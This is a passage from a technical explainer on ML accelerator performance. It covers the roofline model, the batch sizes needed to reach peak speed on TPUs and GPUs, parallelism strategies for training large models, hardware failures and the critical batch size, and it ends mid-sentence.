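The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of operations it performs per byte moved to or from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each example. That is one operation per byte per example, so a layer's arithmetic intensity roughly equals the batch size.

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives the full formula, which also counts the layer's inputs and outputs. For a batch of *n* examples and a layer with *p* inputs and *m* neurons, the chip performs 2*npm* operations. It reads 2*np* bytes of inputs and 2*pm* bytes of weights, and writes 2*nm* bytes of outputs.

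intensity = *npm* / (*np* + *pm* + *nm*)

When *n* is much smaller than *p* and *m*, the weights account for nearly all the bytes and the formula reduces to *n*. The two matrix products in the backward pass use matrices of the same three sizes, so the formula also applies to them.

Inputs and outputs make up a larger share of memory traffic in narrow layers. To reach an intensity of 316, a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 neurons needs a batch of 343, and one with 1,000 of each needs 859. A layer with 632 or fewer of each can't reach it at any batch size, unless the chip keeps some of the inputs and outputs in its on-chip memory. Small networks therefore tend to need larger batches than big ones. This may be one reason utilisation was so low for the smallest *Neurograf v1* model.

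Some steps have low intensity at any batch size. For example, multiplying two lists of 16-bit numbers element by element and adding up the products takes only half an operation per byte, however long the lists are. Most of the steps between matrix multiplications also have low intensity, which is why they took up so much of the running time in the BERT profile.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave a simple formula for the highest speed a program can reach on a given processor:

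attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this looks like the outline of a roof. The line slopes upwards at low intensities, with memory bandwidth setting the slope, until it meets a flat ceiling at the processor's peak speed. A program under the slope is memory-bound, and a program under the ceiling is compute-bound. The ridge point, where the slope meets the ceiling, is the lowest intensity at which the processor can reach its peak speed.

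On Ironwood, a layer with a batch of 1 can reach 7.3 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of the peak. A batch of 32 allows about 234 TFLOP/s, or 10%. Batches larger than 316 don't raise the speed further.

The model also predicts when a faster processor won't help. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 operation per byte would run no faster on the newer processor.

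The roofline is only an upper bound on speed. It assumes that the chip reads data and calculates at the same time. A chip that did one after the other would take up to twice as long. Real chips also fall short of their stated peaks. How To Scale Your Model estimates that H100s and B200s usually reach 80 to 85% of peak and TPUs about 95%.

### How many examples each chip needs

A chip's ridge point is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations it must perform per byte read from memory to reach peak speed. For TPU v2, this is 46 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 × 10⁹ bytes/s ≈ 66 FLOP per byte. With 16-bit weights, each example in the batch contributes 1 FLOP per byte, so TPU v2 needs about 66 examples per batch to reach peak speed.

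With shorter weights, each example contributes more FLOP per byte. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, so each example contributes 4 FLOP per byte. TPU 8t has a ridge point of 12.6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6,528 × 10⁹ = 1,930 FLOP per byte, so it needs 1,930 ÷ 4, or about 480, examples at once.

The table's specifications come from Jouppi and colleagues for the TPUs up to Ironwood, Gupta and Mugazambi for the two newest TPUs, *How To Scale Your Model* for the H100, and Nvidia for Rubin.

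| Chip | Format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOP per byte | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 (2017) | 16-bit | 46 | 700 | 66 | 66 |
| TPU v3 (2018) | 16-bit | 123 | 900 | 137 | 137 |
| TPU v4 (2021) | 16-bit | 275 | 1,200 | 229 | 229 |
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 989 | 3,350 | 295 | 295 |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 16-bit | 459 | 2,765 | 166 | 166 |
| Ironwood (2025) | 16-bit | 2,307 | 7,300 | 316 | 316 |
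| Rubin (2026) | 16-bit | 4,000 | 19,200 | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 35,000 | 19,200 | 1,823 | 456 |
| TPU 8t (2026) | 4-bit | 12,600 | 6,528 | 1,930 | 483 |
| TPU 8i (2026) | 4-bit | 10,100 | 8,601 | 1,174 | 294 |

(Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives Rubin a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, which would lower its two figures to 182 and 398.)

Newer chips generally need more parallel work because their peak speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. TPU 8t needs about seven times as many examples as TPU v2. Among Nvidia's chips, the ratio of peak speed to memory bandwidth rose from 139 FLOP per byte for the V100 to 312 for the B200, according to *PAT* (2025), a paper on faster text generation. Bandwidth is also expensive to add. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026)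 reports that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary memory more than halved between 2022 and 2025.

The trend isn't steady, though. TPU v5p needs fewer examples than TPU v4 because Google more than doubled the bandwidth, and Rubin needs fewer than the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Halving the length of the weights halves the bytes to read, but if it also doubles the peak speed, the number of examples needed stays the same. Ironwood needs 316 examples in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. TPU 8t needs more than Ironwood because its peak speed for a given number format is higher and its bandwidth is lower. Storing the weights in 8 bits but multiplying in 16 reduces the number needed, because it halves the bytes without changing the speed of the arithmetic. On TPU v5e, a smaller chip, this cuts the number from 240 to 120.

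For language models, an example here means a token, and training supplies plenty of them. How To Scale Your Model describes a batch of 512 texts with 4,096 tokens each, divided among 128 GPUs. Each GPU gets 16,384 tokens, about 55 times as many as an H100 needs. Mixture-of-experts models need more because each sub-network sees only some of the tokens. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, Ironwood needs a batch of about 10,000 tokens to supply each of them with 316. (Whether such large batches also make training more efficient is a separate question, which depends on the critical batch size.)

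### What Google measured on the first TPU

The first TPU needed more examples at once than any of its successors. Its ordinary memory chips had a bandwidth of 34 GB/s, a twentieth of TPU v2's, so it needed a batch of about 1,350 examples to reach its peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

Jouppi and colleagues (2017) measured six applications that represented 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centres. MLPs are networks of fully connected layers, LSTMs process a sequence step by step, and CNNs are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. The roofline limits in the table follow from the chip's bandwidth and the number of times it used each weight.

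| Application | Batch size | Uses of each weight per read | Roofline limit (trillion operations/s) | Measured (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 8 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 32 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

Memory bandwidth limited the first four applications, which together made up about 90% of the TPU's work. While running them, the chip spent 44 to 62% of its cycles waiting for weights. For three of the four, the roofline predicts the measured speed to within about 15%.

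LSTM1 reached less than half of its limit, probably because its matrices fit the hardware badly. One of them measures 600 by 600, so it needs nine blocks of 256 by 256, and almost 40% of what the chip loads is padding. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a larger systolic array, 512 by 512, would take 32 microseconds for that matrix instead of 18.

In simulations, quadrupling the TPU's memory bandwidth made the applications three times as fast on average, while quadrupling its clock speed did almost nothing for the MLPs and LSTMs. With the graphics memory that Nvidia's K80 GPU already used, the TPU would have needed a batch of only about 250 and would have run Google's mix of work about three times as fast, even counting the time spent on the host server.

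Larger batches would have helped too, but they would have made responses too slow. In 2014, some people at Google expected batches to be large enough for the TPU to reach its peak performance, and the designers sized its main buffer for batches of up to 2,048. But the developers of user-facing services preferred fast responses. One team that had asked for a limit of 10 milliseconds in 2014 tightened it to 7 when it moved its application to the TPU.

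MLP0, the 20-million-weight network from the earlier latency example, had the same 7-millisecond limit. Under that limit the TPU kept 80% of its highest throughput, the CPU 42% and the K80 37%. With a batch of 64, the K80 could process 36,465 examples per second, but its response time was 8.3 milliseconds. A batch of 16 met the limit but reduced throughput to 13,461 examples per second. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the TPU's advantage to its simple design, which makes running times more predictable.

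Even at 13% of its peak speed, the TPU ran MLP0 41 times as fast as the CPU.

### Convolutional networks get by with small batches

CNN0 reached 93% of the TPU's peak with a batch of only 8. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image or game board, so the chip uses each weight many times for a single example. For CNN0, it uses each weight 361 times per example (2,888 ÷ 8).

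A 19 by 19 Go board also has 361 points. Jouppi and colleagues say that one of their two convolutional networks came from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the other from an image classifier, but they don't say which is which. CNN0 is probably AlphaGo's. All 16 of its layers are convolutional, while 13 of CNN1's 89 layers shrink the image, as one would expect in an image classifier.

A single Go position uses each weight 361 times. By the roofline model, the first TPU required 1,350 uses of each weight to stay busy, so four positions would have been enough. Ironwood requires only 316, but it would also have to move the position's own data and fill its systolic arrays, so one position would not quite be enough.

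CNN1 shows why an average intensity can be misleading. It used each weight 1,750 times on average, more than enough for full speed, but reached only 15% of the peak. Four of its layers were fully connected and used each weight only 32 times, once per example. The chip spent about 35% of its cycles waiting for weights, mostly in those four layers. Some convolutional layers were also too narrow for the systolic array, so about half of the array's cells held no useful weights even when the array was running. Jouppi and colleagues suggest combining several batches of 32 into a batch of 128 after the convolutional layers, before the fully connected ones.

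Transformers reuse weights less than convolutional networks do when they process one example at a time. Yüzügüler, Sönmez and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-out Systolic Arrays*, found that convolutional networks used each weight about 15 times as often on average. In their transformers, the length of the text limited each weight to a few hundred uses per example. They also point out that without enough reuse, a systolic array finishes with one block of weights before the next has loaded, and the whole array has to wait. Loading a block took the first TPU 256 cycles, so a batch smaller than 256 left the array idle part of the time even when the weights were already on the chip.

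### Text generated one token at a time

When a language model answers a question, the accelerator first processes all the question's tokens together, which Ma and Patterson compare to training. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, the batch size is 1, and for each new token the chip has to read all the weights it needs.

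The operator can raise the batch size by generating answers for many users at once. This spreads the cost of reading the weights, but it doesn't help with attention. The model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, and each conversation has its own. Adding a user adds as many bytes to read as it adds work, so the arithmetic intensity of this step stays about the same. (Many newer models raise it somewhat by letting several parts of the attention mechanism share the same stored results.)

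Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, measured the effect on an H100 running OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. With batches of up to 256 requests, throughput rose 33.8-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. A roofline estimate based only on the weights would predict almost 256 times the throughput of a single request, since 256 is below the H100's threshold of 295. In the attention step, the H100 spent more than half of its cycles waiting for data.

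Reading the stored results accounts for most of the shortfall, according to a rough calculation. The model's weights take up 5.4 GB, and the stored results for 256 requests of the experiment's average length take up about 28 GB. Each step therefore reads about six times as much data as it does for one request, which limits the gain to a factor of around 43.

Large models have the same problem. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculated the arithmetic intensity of generating text for 32 users at once. It was 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. The modelled chip, based on Nvidia's Blackwell, would need about 560 to reach its peak speed, so the two models could use at most 7% and 16% of that speed.

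### Bandwidth, capacity and latency

Memory bandwidth determines how fast a chip can read its data, and memory capacity determines how much data it can hold. Limited capacity can rule out a larger batch that would make better use of the bandwidth. Davies and colleagues estimate that serving Llama 3 405B to 32 users, each with a text of about 64,000 tokens, takes at least 881 GB of memory. That is more than four Ironwood chips can hold, yet the batch is only about a tenth of the size Ironwood needs. Capacity also limits training, because the chips must hold gradients and intermediate results as well.

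Adding memory without adding bandwidth makes each step slower if the operator fills the extra memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a TPU v5e takes 19 milliseconds to read all 16 GB of its memory. If the weights and the users' stored results fill that memory, every token takes at least 19 milliseconds, and a 512-token answer takes almost 10 seconds.

A latency limit can be a deadline, such as the 7 milliseconds for MLP0, or a fixed delay that faster memory or arithmetic cannot shorten. Fixed delays matter most when many chips generate text together. The chips exchange results several times per layer, and Ma and Patterson note that these messages are small, so the delay before a message arrives matters more than the bandwidth of the links.

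Davies and colleagues add these delays to the roofline model:

time per step = the longer of (computing time, memory time) + waiting time

If each layer requires three exchanges between chips, and each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips are involved, Llama 3 405B, with its 126 layers, spends 0.57 milliseconds per token waiting for them. With 128 chips, the calculated top speed for one user is 776 tokens per second, or 1.29 milliseconds per token, and waiting takes up 44% of that time. Even with unlimited memory bandwidth, the speed couldn't exceed about 1,760 tokens per second.

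Fixed delays can also raise the batch size a small network needs. Kochura, Gordienko and colleagues (2018), in *Batch Size Influence on Performance of Graphic and Tensor Processing Units*, trained a small convolutional network on images of 28 by 28 pixels. Four TPU v2 chips were faster than a K80 GPU only when each batch held more than 512 images. This was likely because the arithmetic was so brief that the fixed delay in starting each step took up most of the time. Memory bandwidth is unlikely to be the reason, since convolutional networks reuse their weights so much.

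Google designed TPU 8i, its chip for running trained models, with all three limits in mind. It has 20% less peak speed than TPU 8t but 32% more memory bandwidth, a third more HBM and three times as much on-chip memory. Google also changed how the chips are connected, so that a message between any two of 1,024 chips passes over at most 7 links instead of 16. A comparison based on peak speed alone would rank TPU 8i below TPU 8t. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI proposed that comparisons of inference hardware should include memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s.

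## How a large model is split across many chips

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as storing its weights, so most large models don't fit on one accelerator. Even a model that did fit would take far too long to train on a single chip. Developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to send each other weights, gradients or intermediate results at every step. A good division lets the chips exchange this data while they are calculating, so they rarely wait for the network.

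### The memory budget

A common recipe for mixed-precision training takes 16 bytes per parameter:

| What the chips store | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the matrix multiplications | BF16 | 2 |
| Gradients | BF16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of each gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of each squared gradient | FP32 | 4 |

Adam, the most common method for updating weights, uses the two running averages to set the size of each update. The averages and the master copy together make up the optimizer state.

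At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 TB of memory. An Ironwood chip has 192 GiB of HBM, or about 206 GB, so it takes at least six chips just to hold the model.

Estimates of training memory per parameter vary with the number formats used and with what is counted. *Memory*, a case study by Edward Yang, puts DeepSeek-V3 at 14 bytes per parameter, because DeepSeek kept the gradients in FP32 but the optimizer's two running averages in BF16. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, counts only 10 bytes because it leaves out the gradients and a separate master copy of the weights.

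The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, and these grow with the batch size. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B with a batch of 4 million tokens, where saving four results per layer for every token takes about 21 TB. That is almost 20 times as much as everything else the chips store. A program can reduce this by recomputing more of the results, or by processing the batch in smaller pieces (microbatches) and adding up their gradients.

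The main reason to use thousands of chips is usually to shorten training, rather than to fit the model in memory. The guide estimates that 225 TPU v5p chips could hold Llama 3 70B and its activations, but training would take almost five years. With 8,960 chips it would take 44 days, assuming 40% utilisation.

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip keeps a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. These gradients differ because the examples differ. The chips then perform an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients and gives every chip the total, so they all make the same update.

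Most of this traffic can hide behind computation. The backward pass finishes the last layer's gradient first, so the chips can exchange it while they work on the earlier layers. For a layer with *P* weights and *b* tokens per chip, the backward pass takes 4*Pb* FLOP. The gradient takes up 2*P* bytes in BF16, and in an all-reduce each chip sends about twice that. If *C* is the chip's peak speed and *W* is the rate at which it can send data to other chips, the computation takes at least as long as the communication when

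4*Pb* / *C* ≥ 4*P* / *W*, or *b* ≥ *C* / *W*

The roofline rule applies here too, with network bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. Layer size cancels out, so only the number of tokens per chip determines whether the network limits training speed. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the threshold for avoiding that limit at 850 tokens for a TPU v5p that uses all its links. Ironwood has five times the peak speed but links of the same speed, which raises its threshold to about 3,800.

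Keeping a full copy of the model on every chip wastes a lot of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, an Ironwood chip could hold at most 13 billion parameters, and that would leave no room for activations.

Sharded data parallelism, also known as FSDP or ZeRO, removes the duplication. Each chip permanently stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A training step then works like this:

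1. Just before a layer runs, the chips send each other their slices of its weights (an all-gather), so each chip briefly has the whole layer.
2. Each chip multiplies its own tokens by the weights and then discards the slices that belong to other chips.
3. In the backward pass, the chips gather the weights again. They add up the gradients in a reduce-scatter, which gives each chip the total for its own slice only.
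4. Each chip updates its slice.

An all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so the backward pass sends as much data as before. The forward pass now sends data too, but this can overlap with its computation, and the threshold stays at *C* / *W*. In theory, a developer with a large enough batch can therefore save memory without slowing training.

Both methods run into trouble when the number of chips grows faster than the batch. Each chip then has fewer tokens, while the amount of data it must exchange stays the same. (The critical batch size limits how far a larger batch can help.)

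### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer among chips. The largest part of a transformer layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by one matrix to produce a longer list, then by a second matrix that shortens it again. With four chips, each takes a quarter of the longer list and the matching parts of both matrices. Each chip then computes a partial sum for every output, and the chips add these sums together.

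The chips now exchange activations, and the next multiplication can't start until they arrive. A program can hide some of the delay by dividing the multiplication into pieces, but this is harder than hiding a gradient exchange. A bigger batch doesn't help, because it increases computation and traffic in the same proportion. Instead, each chip's slice has to be wider than *C* / *W* neurons, which is about 2,550 along one axis of a TPU v5p's network. Llama 3 70B has 28,672 neurons in the middle of each layer, enough for 11 chips along one axis or 22 along two.

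Slices can also become too thin to fill the matrix units. Dividing a layer of 2,048 neurons among 16 chips leaves each chip with 128, half the width of an Ironwood array. Wide layers reach the network limit long before this happens, but the small sub-networks in mixture-of-experts models can run into this problem. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of how to lay out such models, found it better to give each chip whole sub-networks than to slice them.

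Tensor parallelism is most useful when combined with sharded data parallelism. If four chips share each layer, each chip gathers only a quarter of the weights, and if many groups share the batch, each group exchanges activations for only a few tokens. On a TPU v5p, the best mix of the two reduces the minimum batch from 850 tokens per chip to 2,550² / (2 × 28,672), or about 113.

### Pipeline parallelism

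In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a set of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first stage processes some tokens and sends the resulting activations to the second, and the backward pass later runs through the stages in reverse order. Stages exchange activations only at the boundaries between them, so pipelining works even over slow links.

The difficulty is that stages spend time waiting for each other. Developers reduce this by sending microbatches through one after another, so that several stages can work at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for *P* stages and *M* microbatches:

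idle share = (*P* − 1) / (*P* + *M* − 1)

With 8 stages, the chips are idle 88% of the time with one microbatch, 47% with 8 and 18% with 32. The measurements in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* fit this pattern. Utilisation differed by a factor of up to 3.1 between layouts, and the number of microbatches per stage explained almost all of the difference. Using more than four per stage improved utilisation only slightly.

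More microbatches require either a larger batch or smaller microbatches, and smaller microbatches use each weight fewer times per read. DeepSeek instead filled the gaps by delaying part of the backward pass. Each stage first computes the gradient that the previous stage needs, then computes its own weight gradients when it would otherwise be idle. This complicates the program, and memory remains a constraint. In an improved version of DeepSeek's schedule with 8 stages, each stage has to hold the activations of 8.5 microbatches at once, according to Yang.

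Pipelining also works poorly with fully sharded weights, because the chips would have to gather each layer's weights again for every microbatch. Developers who use a pipeline therefore often shard only the optimizer state.

A model can be split into fewer pipeline stages when each chip has more memory. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that trained for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Its developers had split their previous model into 16 stages on H200s. The B200's larger memory let them use 8, which reduced the idle time.

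### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models make ordinary data parallelism inefficient because the chips have to exchange gradients for every sub-network, or expert, but each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts per token, so each GPU needs 32 times as many tokens as it would without this sparsity for computation to take as long as communication. On H100s, that would be about 79,000 tokens per GPU.

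Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. In each layer, a chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and those chips send the results back. Developers call this pattern all-to-all, because any chip may need to send data to any other. It happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and the computation often has to wait for it.

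Suppose a token consists of *D* numbers and an expert has *F* neurons. Sending the token there and back takes 4*D* bytes, and the expert's two matrices do 4*DF* FLOP of work on it. The traffic can hide behind the computation if *F* is greater than *C* / *W*. *How to Think About GPUs*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, gives figures that put this limit at about 2,200 neurons for H100s in the same 8-GPU server and about 20,000 between servers. (Many experts have a third matrix, which lowers both limits by a third.)

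DeepSeek-V3's experts have only 2,048 neurons each, too few to make unrestricted traffic between servers practical. According to *expert parallelism*, a page of engineering notes, DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. GPUs within a server could pass tokens to one another over faster links.

Many small experts also mean many small matrix multiplications. The same notes cite an Nvidia measurement in which matrix multiplication took 70% of the running time in ordinary transformers but only 50% in mixture-of-experts models. Some experts are also used more than others, and the chips that hold them can keep the rest waiting. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) used random routing to get a stable reference for its speed tests, which is sensible for comparing software but probably makes the results somewhat better than in real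 training.

### A layout for Llama 3 70B

*How To Scale Your Model* includes an example with a batch of 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens each, about 4.2 million tokens in all. Divided across a full TPU v5p pod of 8,960 chips, this gives each chip 468 tokens. That is too few to use sharded data parallelism alone, which needs 850 tokens per chip, but well above the 113 needed when it is combined with another form of parallelism.

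The guide calculates that about 1,600 data-parallel groups would be ideal and rounds up to 2,048, with four chips in each. This uses 8,192 chips and leaves 768 spare. Each group handles half a text, or 2,048 tokens, which is 512 tokens per chip. Within a group, each chip holds 7,168 of a layer's 28,672 neurons, so its matrices are easily large enough to keep the systolic arrays busy.

The guide's formulas also give the times for the forward pass through the two large matrices of one layer:

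| Layout on 8,192 chips | Computation | Moving weights | Moving activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded data parallelism only | 1.05 ms | 1.74 ms | none |
| 2,048 groups of 4 chips | 1.05 ms | 0.65 ms | 0.37 ms |

Under sharded data parallelism, the layer would take at least 66% longer than its arithmetic alone. The mixed layout's communication adds no time if the program overlaps it perfectly with the computation. If none of the activation traffic could be overlapped, the layer would take about 1.42 ms.

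Training runs on GPUs usually combine more kinds of splitting:

| Model | Chips | Tensor | Pipeline | Expert | Data | Tokens per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (worked example) | 8,192 TPU v5p | 4 | – | – | 2,048 | 512 |
| Llama 3, Meta's own run | 16,384 H100 | 8 | 16 | – | 128 | about 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | – | 16 | 64 | 2 | about 30,000 |
| A.X K2 | 512 B200 | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | – |

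Multiplying the numbers of ways in each row gives the number of chips. Meta's run had only about 1,000 tokens per GPU, although data parallelism alone needs about 2,500 on H100s. The smaller number was enough because the model was split into 16 pipeline stages, so each GPU had to exchange gradients for only a sixteenth of the layers.

### The torus and the switched rack

Google connects its training TPUs in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which every row of chips wraps around to form a ring. Each chip links directly to six neighbours. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, and each link carries 100 GB/s in each direction.

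Rings suit all-gathers and reduce-scatters because each chip only passes pieces of data to its neighbours until they have gone all the way round. A developer can use one axis of the torus for tensor parallelism and the other two for sharded data parallelism. Expert parallelism is harder, because a message between distant chips has to pass through many others. Gupta and Mugazambi say this is why TPU 8i uses a different network. Google kept the torus for its training chip, TPU 8t, but enlarged the pod to 9,600 chips and doubled the bandwidth between them.

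One broken machine leaves a hole in the torus. Jouppi and colleagues describe how Google deals with this. Ordinary cables connect 64 chips into a 4 by 4 by 4 cube that fills one rack. Optical fibres run from the cube's six faces to switches in which tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre to another. By turning the mirrors, Google can form a torus from any working cubes in the pod. A job of 2,048 chips needs 32 cubes, so an Ironwood pod of 144 cubes can run four such jobs and still have 16 spare.

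Without the switches, the host servers would have to be extremely reliable. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 of them. If each worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at the same time only 10% of the time.

Nvidia's current racks hold 72 GPUs, connected by switches that let every GPU reach every other in one hop. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s to the others in its rack. Nvidia lists the connection to other racks at 800 gigabits per second per GPU, or 100 GB/s, a ninth as much. For Rubin, Nvidia's specifications list 3 TB/s inside the rack and 0.45 TB/s outside it.

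The rack therefore suits tensor and expert parallelism, and the slower network between racks suits pipeline and data parallelism. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* found that expert parallelism helped within the fast-linked group and hurt beyond it. DeepSeek had to spread its 64-way expert parallelism over eight servers, but 64 GPUs now fit in one fast-linked rack.

Data parallelism works better over slow links between groups, because the GPUs in a group, or the TPUs in a pod, can first add up their gradients and then send only the total. A TPU v5p can send only about 6 GB/s outside its pod, but *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that data parallelism between pods needs a batch of just 71,000 tokens per pod, or 8 per chip. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google split its first Gemini models within each pod and used data parallelism between pods in several data centres.

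All these thresholds hold only if links reach their stated speeds. On an H100 server, GPUs exchange a 58 MB block, a realistic size for Llama 3 70B, at about 150 GB/s instead of the stated 450 GB/s. TPUs come close to full speed with smaller messages.

### Utilisation in practice

Tuned benchmarks run much faster than some real training runs. Nvidia reports 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300 GPUs, and only 1.5% less per GPU on 1,024. Training of Reflection's Beam model reached about 470 TFLOP/s in steady running, or 21% of a 2,250 TFLOP/s peak.

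Nvidia doesn't state which number format it used. Its result would be 73% of the GPU's 16-bit peak, which is hard to believe for a mixture-of-experts model, or about 37% of the 8-bit peak, which is more plausible. The models also differ, so the comparison with Beam is rough. But software clearly has a large effect on speed. Nvidia says six months of software work made the same GB300 hardware 1.5 times as fast with one training program and nearly ten times as fast with another.

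Developers can avoid poor layouts without testing every option. A model in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* predicted utilisation with an average error of 9 to 13% and almost always identified the five best layouts.

### Time lost to failures

In ordinary synchronous training, every step needs results from all the chips. As *SCOUT* (2026) points out, a step is only as fast as its slowest required participant and stops if any required participant stops. Large runs therefore fail often, even when each chip is reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them.

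That is one interruption per 5.8 years of running a single GPU. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every half hour. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone, even if each link lasts five years on average.

To recover, the program goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer state, and repeats the work done since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 103 recoveries during the 21.9-day run. The median time before training resumed was 9.7 minutes, and more than half of that was spent detecting the failure, shutting down the job and finding new machines. At that length, the recoveries would have taken about 3% of the run. The run lost 23% in total, including 8% to other uses of the cluster, so repeated work and longer outages probably took more time than restarts of typical length.

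Google lost less time with Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several TPU v5p pods in different data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that when some chips fail, training continues on the rest at about 97% of normal throughput. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when the system had to wait for replacements. The TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on these adjustments, and the other half on rare cases in which the adjustments failed.

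| Run | Chips | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | TPU v4 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100 | over 90% |
| ByteRobust, a fault-tolerant training system | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Beam | 6,144 GPUs | 77% |

The definitions differ. Reflection counts only steps that the final model kept, whereas Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 is the time spent computing, which could include steps it later discarded. Useful time is also separate from utilisation, since a chip can be computing all day at a fifth of its peak speed. Beam's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 13% of what its cluster could have done in 21.9 days at peak speed. (Slow running after restarts pulled its average utilisation down to 18%, below the steady 21%.)

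Some faults don't stop the run. A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without any error message, and Google expected this to affect the first Gemini run every week or two. For Gemini 2.5, its system immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the chips' intermediate results to find the faulty one. Ironwood also has circuits that use otherwise idle time to repeat randomly chosen vector operations. Other faults only slow a component down, but this can hold up every chip in the job. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion.

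A few bad servers can cause much of the trouble in a cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed 73 days of logs from a cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs. Three of the servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

A more radical remedy is to stop requiring all the chips to finish each step together. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, divides the chips into loosely connected groups, so that a failure in one group doesn't stop the others. In its simulations, the share of useful time stayed high even though each chip failed once a year on average, almost six times as often as in the Llama 3 run. That share is based on the steps the chips complete and doesn't reflect how much the model learns from each one.

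## How far adding chips can speed up training

Adding chips shortens training only if there is enough work for all of them to do at once. In data parallelism, that work comes from the examples in each batch, because weight updates have to happen one after another. But beyond a certain batch size, extra examples hardly improve each update. Each update also takes a minimum amount of time, however many chips share the work.

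### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

The gradient from a batch is only an estimate. The true gradient is the average over all possible training data, and the gradient from any single example differs from it at random. Averaging over *B* examples divides the variance of this noise by *B*. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compared the noise with the signal. In its simple form, their gradient noise scale is the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. From a simplified picture of how the loss changes near the current weights, they derived the best improvement one step can make:

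improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + noise scale / *B*)

With a noise scale of 1,000, a training step achieves 1% of the largest possible improvement with a batch of 10, 9% with 100, 50% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each step becomes about nine times as useful when the batch grows from 10 to 100, but less than twice as useful when it grows from 1,000 to 10,000.

For a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps, *S*, and the number of examples, *E*, needed to reach a given loss:

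(*S* / *S*min − 1) × (*E* / *E*min − 1) = 1

*S*min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches, and *E*min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is *E*min / *S*min. If a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, its critical batch size is 1 million tokens, and the formula gives these results:

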